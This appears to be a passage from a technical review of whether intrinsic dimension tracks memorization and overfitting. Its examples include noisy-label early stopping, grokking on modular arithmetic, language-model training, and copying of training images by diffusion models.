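Label Wave chose an epoch only 0.15 points below the best one on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 below on CIFAR-100. Its lead over held-out accuracy reflects both the stopping signal and the amount of training data, because it trained on all the data while the other networks trained on 5 to 30% less. To separate these effects, Yuan and colleagues computed both signals on subsets of equal size and measured how well each ranked the epochs by test accuracy. They report that Label Wave ranked them better, but show the result only as a plot. They also leave unclear whether the held-out labels were noisy. The introduction discusses unreliable validation labels, but the description of the basic setup mentions noise only in the 80% of the data used for training.

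Across more than 40 settings, Label Wave's accuracy always differed from the best epoch's by less than one point. The difference was 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 with the worst human labels, 0.44 on Clothing1M and 0.34 on WebVision. In two settings, one with a learning rate of 0.01 and the other with a batch size of 64, the paper reports a higher accuracy for Label Wave than for the best epoch, which is impossible if both figures come from the same runs.

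Label Wave does not work when there is little or no label noise, or when strong regularization prevents the unstable stage. Yuan and colleagues point out that early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases. The method still worked with moderate regularization, losing between 0.15 and 0.71 points under various combinations of batch normalization, data augmentation, dropout and image mixing.

The training method often matters more than the stopping signal. On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, the early-learning regularization of Liu and colleagues reached 90.2% accuracy at the epoch chosen using 5% held-out data, 90.5% at the epoch chosen using Label Wave, and 90.8% at the best epoch. Ordinary training reached only 81.8% at its best epoch.

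### Testing LID against the other signals

A fair test would compute every signal in the same training runs. Researchers would train each network well past its best epoch, save the weights after every epoch, and then apply stopping rules whose settings they had fixed in advance. For each signal, they would report the stopping epoch and how far its test accuracy falls below that of the best epoch. For example, if test accuracy peaks at 82% and is 80% at the epoch selected using LID, the difference is two percentage points. For held-out accuracy, they would also report how much test accuracy is lost by training on less data.

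The stopping rule should also be the same for all signals. D2L's rule triggers when the score is two standard deviations above its recent mean, while Label Wave's triggers at the first minimum of a moving average. Applying Label Wave's rule to the LID score would show whether a difference comes from the signal or the rule. The test should include runs with correct labels, to reveal false alarms like the one in Ansuini and colleagues' VGG-16, and runs with different learning-rate schedules. Stopping at an epoch chosen in advance would be a useful baseline.

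Yuan and colleagues measured the accuracy lost by stopping with Label Wave, but they did not test LID. The papers that report new D2L runs give its accuracy but not the epoch at which it detected a rise in LID. The effective rank of gradients, which Bathula and Joshi measured, would be another candidate stopping signal if there were a rule for detecting its rise during training.

Like Label Wave, LID needs no clean labels or held-out data, and it adds little to the training time. The LID score uses only 1,280 examples, while Label Wave requires a prediction for every training example in each epoch. This difference matters most for very large datasets.

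LID requires more choices, because the result depends on the layer, the batch size, the number of neighbours and the window. Ma and colleagues require batches large enough that a point's nearest neighbours are close to it, which is harder with many classes. Any stopping rule detects the minimum late, so saving the weights at each new low of the score, as Label Wave does, is safer than going back a single epoch, as D2L does.

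## Overfitting and delayed generalization without corrupted labels

A network can also memorize examples whose labels are correct. If intrinsic dimension tracks memorization in general, it should rise whenever a network overfits, even without label noise. In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models, using a local version of TwoNN. They suggest as a rule of thumb that a falling dimension tends to accompany better performance on new data, while a rising one can indicate overfitting.

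### TwoNN in small neighbourhoods

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes one vector per token. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so the same word gives different points in different sentences. Ruppik and colleagues estimate the dimension as follows:

1. Draw $M$ texts at random from a dataset and run them through the model.
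2. Collect the last layer's vectors for all the tokens, remove duplicates and draw $N$ of the rest at random.
3. For each of these vectors, find its $L$ nearest neighbours in the sample.
4. Apply TwoNN to that neighbourhood alone, which gives one dimension per token.

The average over all $N$ tokens is the mean local dimension. Most experiments used 7,000 texts, 60,000 tokens and 128 neighbours. This gives TwoNN about 128 distance ratios per token, so a single estimate has a standard deviation of roughly 9% from chance alone. A neighbourhood also covers only 0.2% of the sample, compared with 16% of the batch in the LID score of Ma and colleagues. The computation takes about 20 minutes for a typical dataset on two processor cores, but it can run alongside training.

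Small amounts of noise can raise the estimate. Ruppik and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the language model RoBERTa. Weak noise made little difference, but the strongest noise they tried (a parameter of 0.01) raised the estimate by more than one.

They first fine-tuned RoBERTa (trained the finished model further) on 10,000 texts from MultiWOZ, a set of conversations between people. The dimension of MultiWOZ text fell by 1.19 standard deviations, but it hardly changed for Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles (0.08 and 0.10). The fall was similar for MultiWOZ texts that the model had never seen, so it shows that the model had adapted to this kind of text, but we can't use it to identify the individual texts used in training.

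### Emotion classification

To test overfitting, Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, another language model, to sort lines of dialogue into seven emotion classes. They ran eight epochs from each of four random seeds and measured the last layer's intrinsic dimension after each epoch.

The mean local dimension fell from 9.94 before fine-tuning to about 7.25 after the first epoch, then climbed to about 8. The dimension also falls and then rises with noisy labels. Here, the pattern appeared on the training, validation and test texts. Validation loss rose strongly after the first epoch, so the lowest dimension coincided with the lowest validation loss.

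It did not coincide with the best classification. Macro F1, an accuracy measure that counts every class equally, kept improving on the validation texts until about epoch three, while weighted F1, which counts each class by its size, began to decline after epoch two. Both measures left out the largest class, "neutral". Macro F1 can rise while weighted F1 falls if a model improves on rare classes at the expense of common ones. Suppose F1 drops from 0.80 to 0.78 on a class of 900 examples and rises from 0.30 to 0.40 on a class of 100. Macro F1 then rises from 0.55 to 0.59, while weighted F1 falls from 0.750 to 0.742.

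Stopping at the lowest dimension would therefore have meant lower accuracy on the rare emotions. Ruppik and colleagues suggest that the model may have been memorizing rare examples. But macro F1 improved on texts outside the training set, so for two epochs the dimension rose while the model learned something about rare classes that generalized.

The rise was about 0.75, less than the change that slight random noise caused in RoBERTa. A little more scatter among the vectors might produce it. Emotion labels are also a matter of judgement, so the dataset may contain unintentional label noise.

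### Dialogue state tracking

A dialogue state tracker keeps a record of what a user wants, such as a cheap hotel in the north of a city, and updates it after every turn. Ruppik and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based tracker for 20 epochs with six random seeds. They measured joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which the whole record is right.

Validation loss reached its minimum after about 7,500 batches, but the dimension was still falling then, and joint goal accuracy kept improving long afterwards. The dimension levelled off after roughly 25,000 batches, about when accuracy on the validation and test texts stopped improving. The dimension of the training texts followed the same curve, so someone without labelled validation data could have seen that training was not finished.

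Loss can rise while accuracy improves because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. For example, a model that gets 60% of two-way choices right and always gives its answer a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.70. If it later gets 80% right but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, its average loss rises to 0.93.

The learning rate followed a linear schedule, so the dimension and the accuracy might both have levelled off because the training steps were becoming small. Runs of 50 epochs from four seeds make this less likely. In those runs, the dimension also levelled off after about 20 epochs, when the learning rate would still have been about 60% of its peak if it reached zero at the end.

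In this experiment, the dimension tracked accuracy when accuracy and loss diverged, but in emotion classification it tracked the loss when loss and macro F1 diverged. Someone who sees only the dimension cannot tell whether it is tracking the loss or the performance metric.

### Modular addition

Grokking is generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training set. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks that learn arithmetic. A common task is addition modulo a prime number, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 197, 155 + 88 is 243 − 197, or 46.

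There are 38,809 such sums. Ruppik and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on seven training-set sizes, between 10% and 50% of the sums, with five seeds for each size, and followed each run for 60,000 steps. They measured the dimension on training sums only, using 3,000 tokens and 64 neighbours.

Every network soon fitted its training sums almost perfectly, and in every run the dimension rose over the first few thousand steps. It then dropped in the runs that went on to solve the held-out sums. With 10% and 15% of the sums, validation accuracy stayed low and the dimension stayed roughly flat after its rise. (The paper is unclear about 20%. Its text gives success only to runs with more than that, but its plots mark only the 10% and 15% runs as failures.)

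Here the network memorizes first and finds the pattern later, so the dimension changes in the reverse order from the noisy-label curve. Both curves are consistent with dimension rising during memorization. But while stopping when the dimension starts to rise can work with noisy labels, here it would keep a network that has memorized some sums without learning to add.

Even the failed runs generalized a little, though the intrinsic dimension did not reflect this. Their validation accuracy rose to about the share of sums in the training set, then plateaued. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) reports the same plateau. The network probably learns that order doesn't matter, so it can answer 88 + 155 if it has memorized 155 + 88. With 10% of the sums in training, this works for about 10% of the rest.

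In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) reported a near-replication. They used three primes (113, 149 and 197), three training-set sizes and five seeds for each combination, and measured dimension on held-out sums. The mean local dimension modulo 197 rose to about 20 to 25 during memorization and dropped to about 5 when the network generalized. The other primes showed the same pattern. The learning rate was constant after a very short warm-up, so a cut in the rate could not have caused the drop.

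Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found a similar drop earlier, in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (2022). They trained 16 small transformers on division modulo 97, varying the amount of data and the weight decay, and applied TwoNN to all the last-layer activations together. The lowest dimension reached averaged 8.53 in the networks that grokked and 16.16 in those that had not generalized after 40,000 steps. In some runs with little data, however, the dimension jumped briefly just as generalization began before falling, so a rise can mark the start of generalization rather than memorization.

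### Whether the drop comes early enough to predict grokking

Ruppik and colleagues write that the dimension predicts grokking, but in their plots it drops when validation accuracy starts to rise. The drop is still useful because detecting it requires no held-out examples, and training accuracy and loss don't distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

Tang and colleagues measured whether the persistence of loops, the shape measure that Sun and colleagues applied to noisy images, changed before or after test accuracy. In the transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before persistence did. In fully connected networks, the two changed at about the same time. Neither result supports the view that geometric changes precede changes in test accuracy, though intrinsic dimension could behave differently.

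Tang and colleagues also shuffled some of the training labels, which combines label noise and grokking in one experiment. The transformer still grokked with up to 10% of the labels shuffled, but with 20% or more it did not grok within 60,000 steps. For these runs they report persistence but not dimension. Dimension would have been most interesting in the 10% runs, where the network has to learn the rule of addition while fitting labels that break it, so the dimension could rise or fall.

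Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, reports a collapse well ahead of generalization. He used the participation ratio, a measure of linear spread. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along the $i$-th main direction of the activations, the ratio is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Four directions with equal variance give 4. If one has 97% of the variance and the others 1% each, the result is about 1.06.

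In fully connected networks that learned modular addition, the ratio in the deepest hidden layer fell below half its initial value after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, while grokking took 250,000 to 500,000. The collapse came so early that it is a poor guide to when grokking will happen. After losing half of their linear spread, the networks still failed on new sums for hundreds of thousands of steps. The paper also describes the dimension as staying high for most of training and collapsing near the grokking transition. Both descriptions can be true only if the dimension collapsed in more than one stage.

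### Forcing the dimension down

Kazanskii also intervened on the dimension, which most of the work on noisy labels had not done directly. After 2,000 steps he added a penalty on the variance outside the $d^*$ largest directions of each hidden layer:

$$\sum_{j>d^*}\mu_j$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the variance along the direction with the $j$-th largest variance. With well-chosen penalty strength and timing, networks grokked modular addition after about 7,000 steps instead of 362,000. Values of $d^*$ between 16 and 64 worked well. Grokking was slower and less predictable when $d^*$ was 8 or below, or when the penalty started after only 500 or 1,000 steps. Too strong a penalty could prevent grokking. Modular division and the composition of permutations gave similar results.

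This is better evidence for a causal role than two matching curves, but a network can also reduce the penalty without lowering its dimension. Halving all the activations cuts the penalty to a quarter and leaves the participation ratio unchanged, so smaller activations might explain part of the speed-up. The fastest runs had $d^* = 64$, the weakest limit tested, which is odd if low dimension causes the speed-up. Penalizing the total variance, with no favoured directions, would distinguish the two explanations.

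*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compares the weights of 29 transformers that grokked with those of seven that only memorized. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, the effective rank of one weight matrix fell by about 60% in the grokking group and by 15 to 23% in the memorizing group. Rank fell in both groups, so a fall alone does not prove generalization. In fully connected networks, the rank fell by 10.5% in those that grokked and by 1.1% in those trained on random labels. The random-label networks ended at 84% training accuracy, so they had not finished memorizing.

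### A perfect solution with no measurable dimension

In the exact solution to modular addition, a network represents the numbers as evenly spaced points on one or more circles. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, proved that TwoNN fails on such points. On a clock face, the nearest neighbours of 12 are 11 and 1, which are the same distance away. The ratio of the two distances is 1 at every point and its logarithm is 0, so TwoNN divides by zero.

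A little noise makes the ratios between neighbor distances unequal, which lets TwoNN produce a dimension estimate, but Kam and colleagues found that this estimate is inversely proportional to the noise level. In a trained network that solved every held-out sum modulo 47, TwoNN estimated a dimension of 68 for the learned vectors, which had only 64 coordinates.

This shows that a network that generalizes perfectly can have a very high estimated dimension. The more regular the solution, the closer the two distances are to each other and the higher the estimate. This result doesn't refute the drop to about 5, because Tang and colleagues measured the hidden states for thousands of pairs of numbers, whereas Kam and colleagues measured one vector per number.

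### Regularization in image networks

Brown and colleagues also trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay and dropout. All the networks fitted the training set perfectly, so any difference in validation accuracy reflects how well they generalized.

Stronger regularization lowered the dimension of the last layer, and networks with a lower last-layer dimension tended to be more accurate. But the last-layer dimension kept falling even after regularization became too strong and accuracy began to drop. At that point, the dimension also fell early in the network, after the first group of layers, where it is highest. Brown and colleagues found that higher accuracy was associated with a high peak and a low final value. They suggest that an over-regularized network can no longer extract enough varied features from the images.

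If we watched only its last layer, a network would seem to keep improving. Backward correction produced a similar case in the 2018 experiments, where a low LID score came from underfitting. The ratio of peak to final dimension avoids part of this problem, but Brown and colleagues tested it on only one architecture and only at the end of training.

### Expansion and compression in language-model pretraining

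Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large text collection. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined saved versions of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. They took the last layer's vector for the final token of each text and computed these vectors' effective rank, which, like the participation ratio, measures linear spread.

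The training loss fell almost steadily, but the rank went through three phases. The table shows what happened in each phase, including the abilities measured in Pythia models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. SciQ contains multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA contains factual questions without answer choices.

| Phase | Effective rank | Match with short phrases | SciQ accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
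|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | collapses | – | – | – |
| Expansion | rises two- to threefold | rises to its peak | improves | improves little |
| Compression | falls | flat or slightly lower | improves | rises sharply |

Li and colleagues call the third column memorization. To measure it, they used a simple model that finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. They computed how closely the language model's probabilities agreed with those predictions. About 72% of the matching stretches were at most four tokens long.

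So during the expansion phase, the model mainly learns which words tend to follow which. These statistics carry over to new text, and using them is different from reproducing particular documents, so learning them is not memorization in the sense that applies to noisy labels. The improvement on SciQ also suggests this.

A toy model shows that expansion and compression can occur without wrong labels. Li and colleagues analysed a linear network trained with cross-entropy on data in which some classes were much more common than others. The representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Common classes separated first, and the representation spread out. When the network then learned the rare classes, it had no spare directions and reused the dominant ones, which lowered the rank. Compression disappeared if the classes were equally common or the representation had enough dimensions.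 With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the rank only rose.

The low-variance directions also mattered. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten highest-variance directions, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on SciQ dropped from 83.8% to 22.5%. Removing only those ten barely changed the accuracy.

Other measurements of language models link a high dimension to useful processing. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) found a peak of intrinsic dimension in the middle layers of five models. The layers at the peak were the first whose representations worked well for other language tasks. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) reported that this peak emerged during the training of a Pythia model, together with the model's ability to predict human brain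 activity. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), intrinsic dimension first fell sharply during roughly the first 1,000 steps of pretraining, around the time linguistic abilities began to appear. Both high and low values can therefore accompany learning, depending on the layer and the stage of training.

### Fine-tuning larger models

Two studies of Llama models came to opposite conclusions about fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues, in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024), trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions for about three epochs on 756 tasks. LID on two sets of test questions rose together with accuracy, and it dipped at checkpoints where accuracy dipped. They proposed choosing checkpoints by dimension, with a high value as the good sign. That is the opposite of the rule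 of Ruppik and colleagues. (Their estimates used 500 neighbours from samples of 1,000 questions, so "local" here means half of the cloud.)

In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) fine-tuned two Llama models for 15 epochs on 1,000 examples from each of eight datasets. Intrinsic dimension sometimes fell at first and then generally rose, on both training and validation examples. The models tended to overfit after about four epochs. Large gains in validation accuracy sometimes came with a fall in dimension. In general, Janapati and Ji could not confirm the link Yin and colleagues had proposed.

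The length of training may explain much of the disagreement. The dimension rose in both studies, but Yin and colleagues stopped after three epochs on a broad mix of tasks, when the model was still improving. Janapati and Ji trained for 15 epochs on a small dataset, which gives a model far more opportunity to memorize.

Li and colleagues also found that the effective rank of an 8-billion-parameter model rose while it learned from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts, but fewer when given 256, which suggests that it tried a narrower range of solutions.

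### How far the rule holds

The idea that a rising dimension means memorization holds best in modular arithmetic, where the network does memorize first and later finds a rule that replaces thousands of separate sums. However, these experiments reuse the same few networks and tasks. Of the runs by Ruppik and colleagues, only the ten trained on 10% or 15% of the sums clearly failed to generalize, and all ten might have succeeded with more training steps.

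Outside arithmetic tasks, their direct evidence that the dimension rises during overfitting comes from one emotion dataset and four seeds, and macro F1 was still improving during part of that rise. Janapati and Ji's Llama results add eight datasets, but in at least one case the dimension kept rising while validation accuracy levelled off without falling.

The rule failed in instruction tuning and in pretraining, where the dimension or the effective rank rose as models gained abilities that carried over to new questions. It also failed in the image network of Ansuini and colleagues, where the dimension rose despite correct labels and no substantial overfitting. A network may need more directions either to distinguish more things or to store exceptions. Telling these two cases apart still requires measuring performance on new data, which the signal was meant to replace.

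## Memorized examples in generative models

A generative model produces new data, such as images or text, that should resemble its training examples without repeating them. It memorizes an example when it reproduces all or part of it. This doesn't involve labels, so there are no mislabelled examples to become outliers. Researchers also measure a different dimension in image generators, one that describes how many ways a single image could change and still be something the model would produce, whereas in classifiers the dimension describes how the representations of many inputs spread out in a hidden layer.

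Most of this work concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from training images. They generate a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in small steps. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a perfectly trained diffusion model would reproduce its training set, because the training loss is lowest when every generated image is a training image. *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (Feiszli, 2017) had already described this limit for generative models. The probability ends up in spikes on the memorized examples, and each spike has dimension zero because it is a single point.

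### Reading a dimension from a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns the score, which is the direction in which the probability of a noisy image rises fastest. Near the surface on which the model's images lie, the score points back to that surface. The local dimension is the number of independent directions in which the score has no component.

One can calculate this number from the effect of noise on probability density. Let $D$ be the number of values in an image, $\sigma$ the strength of the noise and $p_\sigma(x)$ the density at $x$ after adding the noise. Then, for weak noise,

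$$\mathrm{LID}(x) \approx D + \frac{\partial \ln p_\sigma(x)}{\partial \ln \sigma}$$

If the data are a single point in a plane, then $D = 2$ and doubling the noise cuts the density at that point to a quarter, so the derivative is −2 and the dimension is 0. If the data lie along a line instead, doubling the noise halves the density, so the derivative is −1 and the dimension is 1. The FLIPD estimator computes this formula from the score. The normal bundle method collects scores at many noisy copies of an image, counts the independent directions among them and subtracts that count from $D$.

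### Overfitting and low-dimensional data

In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model memorizes an image when its learned distribution has too low a dimension around that image. They distinguished two cases by comparing the model's local dimension with that of the true distribution behind the training data.

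When memorization comes from overfitting, the model's dimension is lower than the true one. For example, a portrait could vary in pose, lighting and background, but the model reproduces the one photograph it was trained on. More data or a model that generalizes better would help.

In data-driven memorization, the true dimension is low too. If someone asks for Hokusai's print "The Great Wave off Kanagawa", even a perfect model can produce little else. Duplicates in the training set have the same effect. If one exact image has a positive probability of appearing, the true dimension there is zero, and a correct model copies it. Comparing the model's fit on training and test data can't reveal this, so the remedy is to change the data, for example by removing duplicates. Researchers disagree about whether this is a problem. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise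 Curvature Differences* (2026) does not treat it as undesirable memorization.

The framework also covers partial copies. A model may keep the layout of a training photograph and vary only its colours, which gives a dimension that is low but above zero. These copies can be far from the original in pixel values, so a search for near-identical images would miss them.

Ross and colleagues first trained a diffusion model on 100 points from a circle and its centre. One training point lay alone on a sparse stretch of the circle. The model produced near-exact copies of this point, and the estimated dimension there was about 0, although the true dimension is 1. The model also produced copies of the centre, where the true dimension is 0.

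Ross and colleagues then generated 50,000 images from each of two models trained on CIFAR-10, a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (a generator trained to fool a second network). They selected the outputs most similar to training images and sorted them by hand into exact copies, partial copies and non-copies. In both models, the estimated dimension was generally lower for copies. The training images that were copied exactly also had a low dimension, so they attribute exact copying to the data. The training images that the diffusion model partially copied had about the same dimension as other images, which suggests overfitting.

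This division depends on estimating the true dimension from an image's neighbours in the training set. The estimates came from local principal component analysis. Osada (2026) later tested this method in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, where it underestimated the dimension of an artificial 900-dimensional surface by 891. The method may still rank images correctly, but its estimates are weak evidence for deciding which kind of memorization has occurred.

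The largest test used Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model. FLIPD estimated lower dimensions for 86 training images known to be memorized than for 4,251 other images. No method could estimate the true dimension for images of this size, so the test could not separate the two kinds of memorization. A simpler measure, how strongly the caption changes the model's score, seemed to give a clearer signal, but unlike FLIPD, it needs the caption.

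Ross and colleagues also used dimension to reduce copying. They found the words in a prompt that contributed most to a low dimension and had GPT-4 rephrase them. The outputs became less similar to the training images, but the caption-based measure worked equally well for choosing the words. When they optimized the prompt directly for a high dimension, the image generator could produce chaotic textures, so a high dimension does not guarantee a good new image.

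### Separating copies from simple images

Plain images can have a low dimension without being copies. A picture of an object on a white background can vary in fewer ways than a picture of a crowded street, and in the CIFAR-10 experiment this made the estimates for copies and non-copies overlap.

Estimation errors add to the problem. In FLIPD, each direction in which the score pushes back toward the data should subtract 1 from $D$. If 3,000 of these subtractions are all 1% too large or all 1% too small, the estimate is off by 30. Osada found that FLIPD had an average error of 1,241 on an artificial mixture of curved surfaces with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions, in a space with as many dimensions as that of CIFAR-10 images.

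His own estimator counts directions. In directions that the model does not allow, the log-density has a curvature $\lambda$ of about $1/\sigma^2$, while in free directions the curvature is much smaller. Each direction counts as

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1+(|\lambda|/\kappa)^4}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.1}{\sigma^2}$$

A free direction adds about 1 to the total, and a closed one adds 0.0001. Three thousand closed directions add only 0.3, and small errors in their curvature have little effect on it. The average error on the same mixture was 5.2.

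Osada then compared copied and non-copied CIFAR-10 images from a pretrained diffusion model, matching the two groups for complexity by how well the images compress. A random copy had a lower estimated dimension than a random non-copy 99.87% of the time, so dimension helps identify copies even among images of similar complexity. But Osada's estimator also gives plain images low dimensions, so a detector could wrongly flag plain, original images, and the matched comparison does not show how many it would flag in ordinary use.

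### Losing dimensions as data become scarce

In *Losing dimensions*, Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's dimension falls to zero suddenly or gradually. They used diffusion models trained on subsets of five image datasets, with 38 subset sizes per dataset, from two images to the full set. The estimated dimension was stable with around 10,000 images or more, declined gradually between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero with fewer.

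These curves compare finished models, so they don't show how memorization changes during training. The models also trained for the same number of steps on every subset of a dataset, so they repeated each image more often when the subset was smaller. At the listed settings for CIFAR-10, a model trains on each image 1,280 times if it uses all 50,000 images and 64,000 times if it uses 1,000.

A theoretical model by Achilli and colleagues predicts that the dimensions with the highest variance disappear first. Their data had seven directions of variation in a 30-dimensional space, two with a variance of 1 and five with a variance of 0.3. In networks trained on too few examples, the dimension at low noise fell from seven to five as the model lost the two high-variance directions. These directions may be more vulnerable because the same number of points leaves wider gaps along a longer axis. In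 images, the model would therefore memorize the most prominent features before the finer details.

### Detecting memorization during training

Diffusion models usually generalize before they memorize. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reviews evidence that the number of training steps before memorization begins is proportional to the number of training images. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart therefore recommend early stopping in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025). *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (2025) suggests using the quality of the network's internal representations to decide when to stop.

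In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) looked for a geometric warning of memorization by measuring score divergence, or how strongly the score around an image points inward. A loss of free directions would make score divergence more negative, but other changes in the score could too, so it is not an estimate of dimension. The table gives the order of events in a model trained on 1,024 small face photographs from the CelebA dataset.

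| Training step | Event |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | Loss on held-out images reaches its minimum |
| 65,000 | Score divergence separates training images from held-out ones |
| 90,000 | First copies appear among generated images |
| 155,000 | More than 1% of generated images are copies |

The geometric signal appeared 25,000 steps before the first copy but 20,000 steps after the held-out loss began to rise, so someone training the model would get an earlier warning from the loss. The geometric signal is more useful for checking a finished model whose training record is missing. Generated images had nearly the same divergence as training images, so the check can use them instead of the training set, although it also needs similar images that the model wasn't trained on.

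Counting copies among a model's ordinary outputs can miss much of what it has memorized. Verma and colleagues started with a CelebA model that copied training images in 0.1% of its outputs. They repeatedly added noise to the outputs and removed it, and after 500 cycles more than 30% of the images were copies. But some sequences settled on images that matched no training example, such as stripes, so an image that stays stable through these cycles is not necessarily memorized.

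Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, tracked a quantity more closely related to dimension, the effective rank of the network's Jacobian. This matrix describes how the noise predicted by the network responds to small changes in its input. At low noise, the effective rank rose in later checkpoints, as the network memorized more.

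A rising rank here is consistent with a falling dimension, because the Jacobian responds strongly in the directions in which the model's samples cannot vary. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, if samples can vary in 20 directions, the rank is 980 and the dimension is 20. If the model returns only one exact image, samples cannot vary in any direction, so the rank is 1,000 and the dimension is 0.

At intermediate noise, a single direction instead came to dominate the Jacobian as memorization increased. Jaziri and colleagues added a training penalty on the strongest direction, which reduced the share of copies on CelebA from 8.8% to 1.6%. A standard measure of image quality worsened slightly, from 54.9 to 59.8, though removing copies can itself worsen this measure. Like the penalties on classifiers, this one changes more than dimension. It also makes the network less sensitive to its input, so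 the result does not establish that low dimension causes copying.

### Repeated text in language models

*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) tested whether a text's intrinsic dimension affects how likely a model is to memorize it. The experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open language models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. A training text counted as memorized if the model, given its beginning, continued it word for word.

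Arnold estimated the dimension using a different model, BERT, by applying TwoNN separately to each text's token vectors. A passage from a website's privacy policy had a dimension of 2.1, and a travel description of a bay had 9.1. All texts were 150 tokens long, which gives each estimate a random error of at least about 8%. That is small compared with the difference between these two texts.

Arnold sampled 1,000 sequences across three ranges of repetition and compared models with about 0.1, 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. Models memorized more when they were larger and when a text was repeated more often in training. The table shows how memorization changed with dimension.

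| Copies in the training data | Larger models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | falls with dimension | falls with dimension |
| 10 to 99 | falls, but less | rises slightly with dimension |
| 100 to 999 | almost no relation | almost no relation |

Arnold suggests that small models memorize complex texts because they can't compress them. When the training data contains hundreds of copies of a text, repetition affects memorization far more than dimension does. Each point in the plots showing these trends averages at most 40 texts, so the slight rise in memorization with dimension in small models is uncertain.

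Low-dimensional texts may also be easier to guess. A model that has seen thousands of privacy policies could complete a standard sentence correctly without having stored the policy it came from. Comparing the model with one trained without the text would help separate guessing from memorization. BERT's estimate does not depend on GPT-Neo's training, so it can help predict which texts a model will memorize but can't show when memorization begins.

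### Why memorization can raise one dimension and lower another

The table compares the main measurements on classifiers with those on generative models.

| What researchers measured | Change with memorization |
|---|---|
| Classifier's representations of many images (LID score) | rises with wrong labels |
| Region of inputs that a classifier assigns to one class | falls with random labels |
| Image generator's distribution around one image | falls |
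| Jacobian of a diffusion model at low noise (effective rank) | rises |
| BERT's token vectors for one text | lower in memorized texts, when copies are few |

The LID score depends on the distances between different images, which change when a classifier fits wrong labels. The local dimension of a generator describes how a single image can vary, and copying removes that variation. The measurement by Fort and colleagues, in the second row, is closer to the generator's local dimension because it also concerns how freely an image can change.

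Suppose a generator has memorized all of MNIST and outputs only exact training images. Its outputs are isolated points, so the local dimension is 0 everywhere. If we collect one copy of each output and apply TwoNN to the whole collection, we get about 13, the value Ansuini and colleagues found for the MNIST images. A model that generalized perfectly would also give about 13, so only the local measurement would distinguish the two models.

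The estimated dimension also depends on scale. Suppose a model returns the same CIFAR-10 image every time, with faint independent noise on each of its 3,072 values. The outputs look like a single point, with dimension 0, at scales much larger than the noise, but vary in all 3,072 directions at much smaller scales. A nearest-neighbour estimate computed only on these outputs would measure the noise and come out high, even though every output is a copy.

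A fixed threshold is unreliable even for one estimator. When Jaziri and colleagues chose a threshold for FLIPD on separate calibration images, it detected 44% of the copies from one CelebA model and wrongly flagged 7% of the other images. For a second type of generator, it detected 31% and wrongly flagged 11%. A higher-dimensional dataset also does not necessarily protect against copying. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025) found memorization in models that generate neural network weights, although the weights had a higher intrinsic dimension than images, and left open whether the memorization and the higher dimension were connected.

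Whether an LID score counts as low or high depends on what it is compared with. Researchers can compare a classifier's score with those from earlier epochs of the same run. Detecting overfitting in a generated image requires knowing the true dimension of the data at that point, which Ross and colleagues had no way to estimate for Stable Diffusion.
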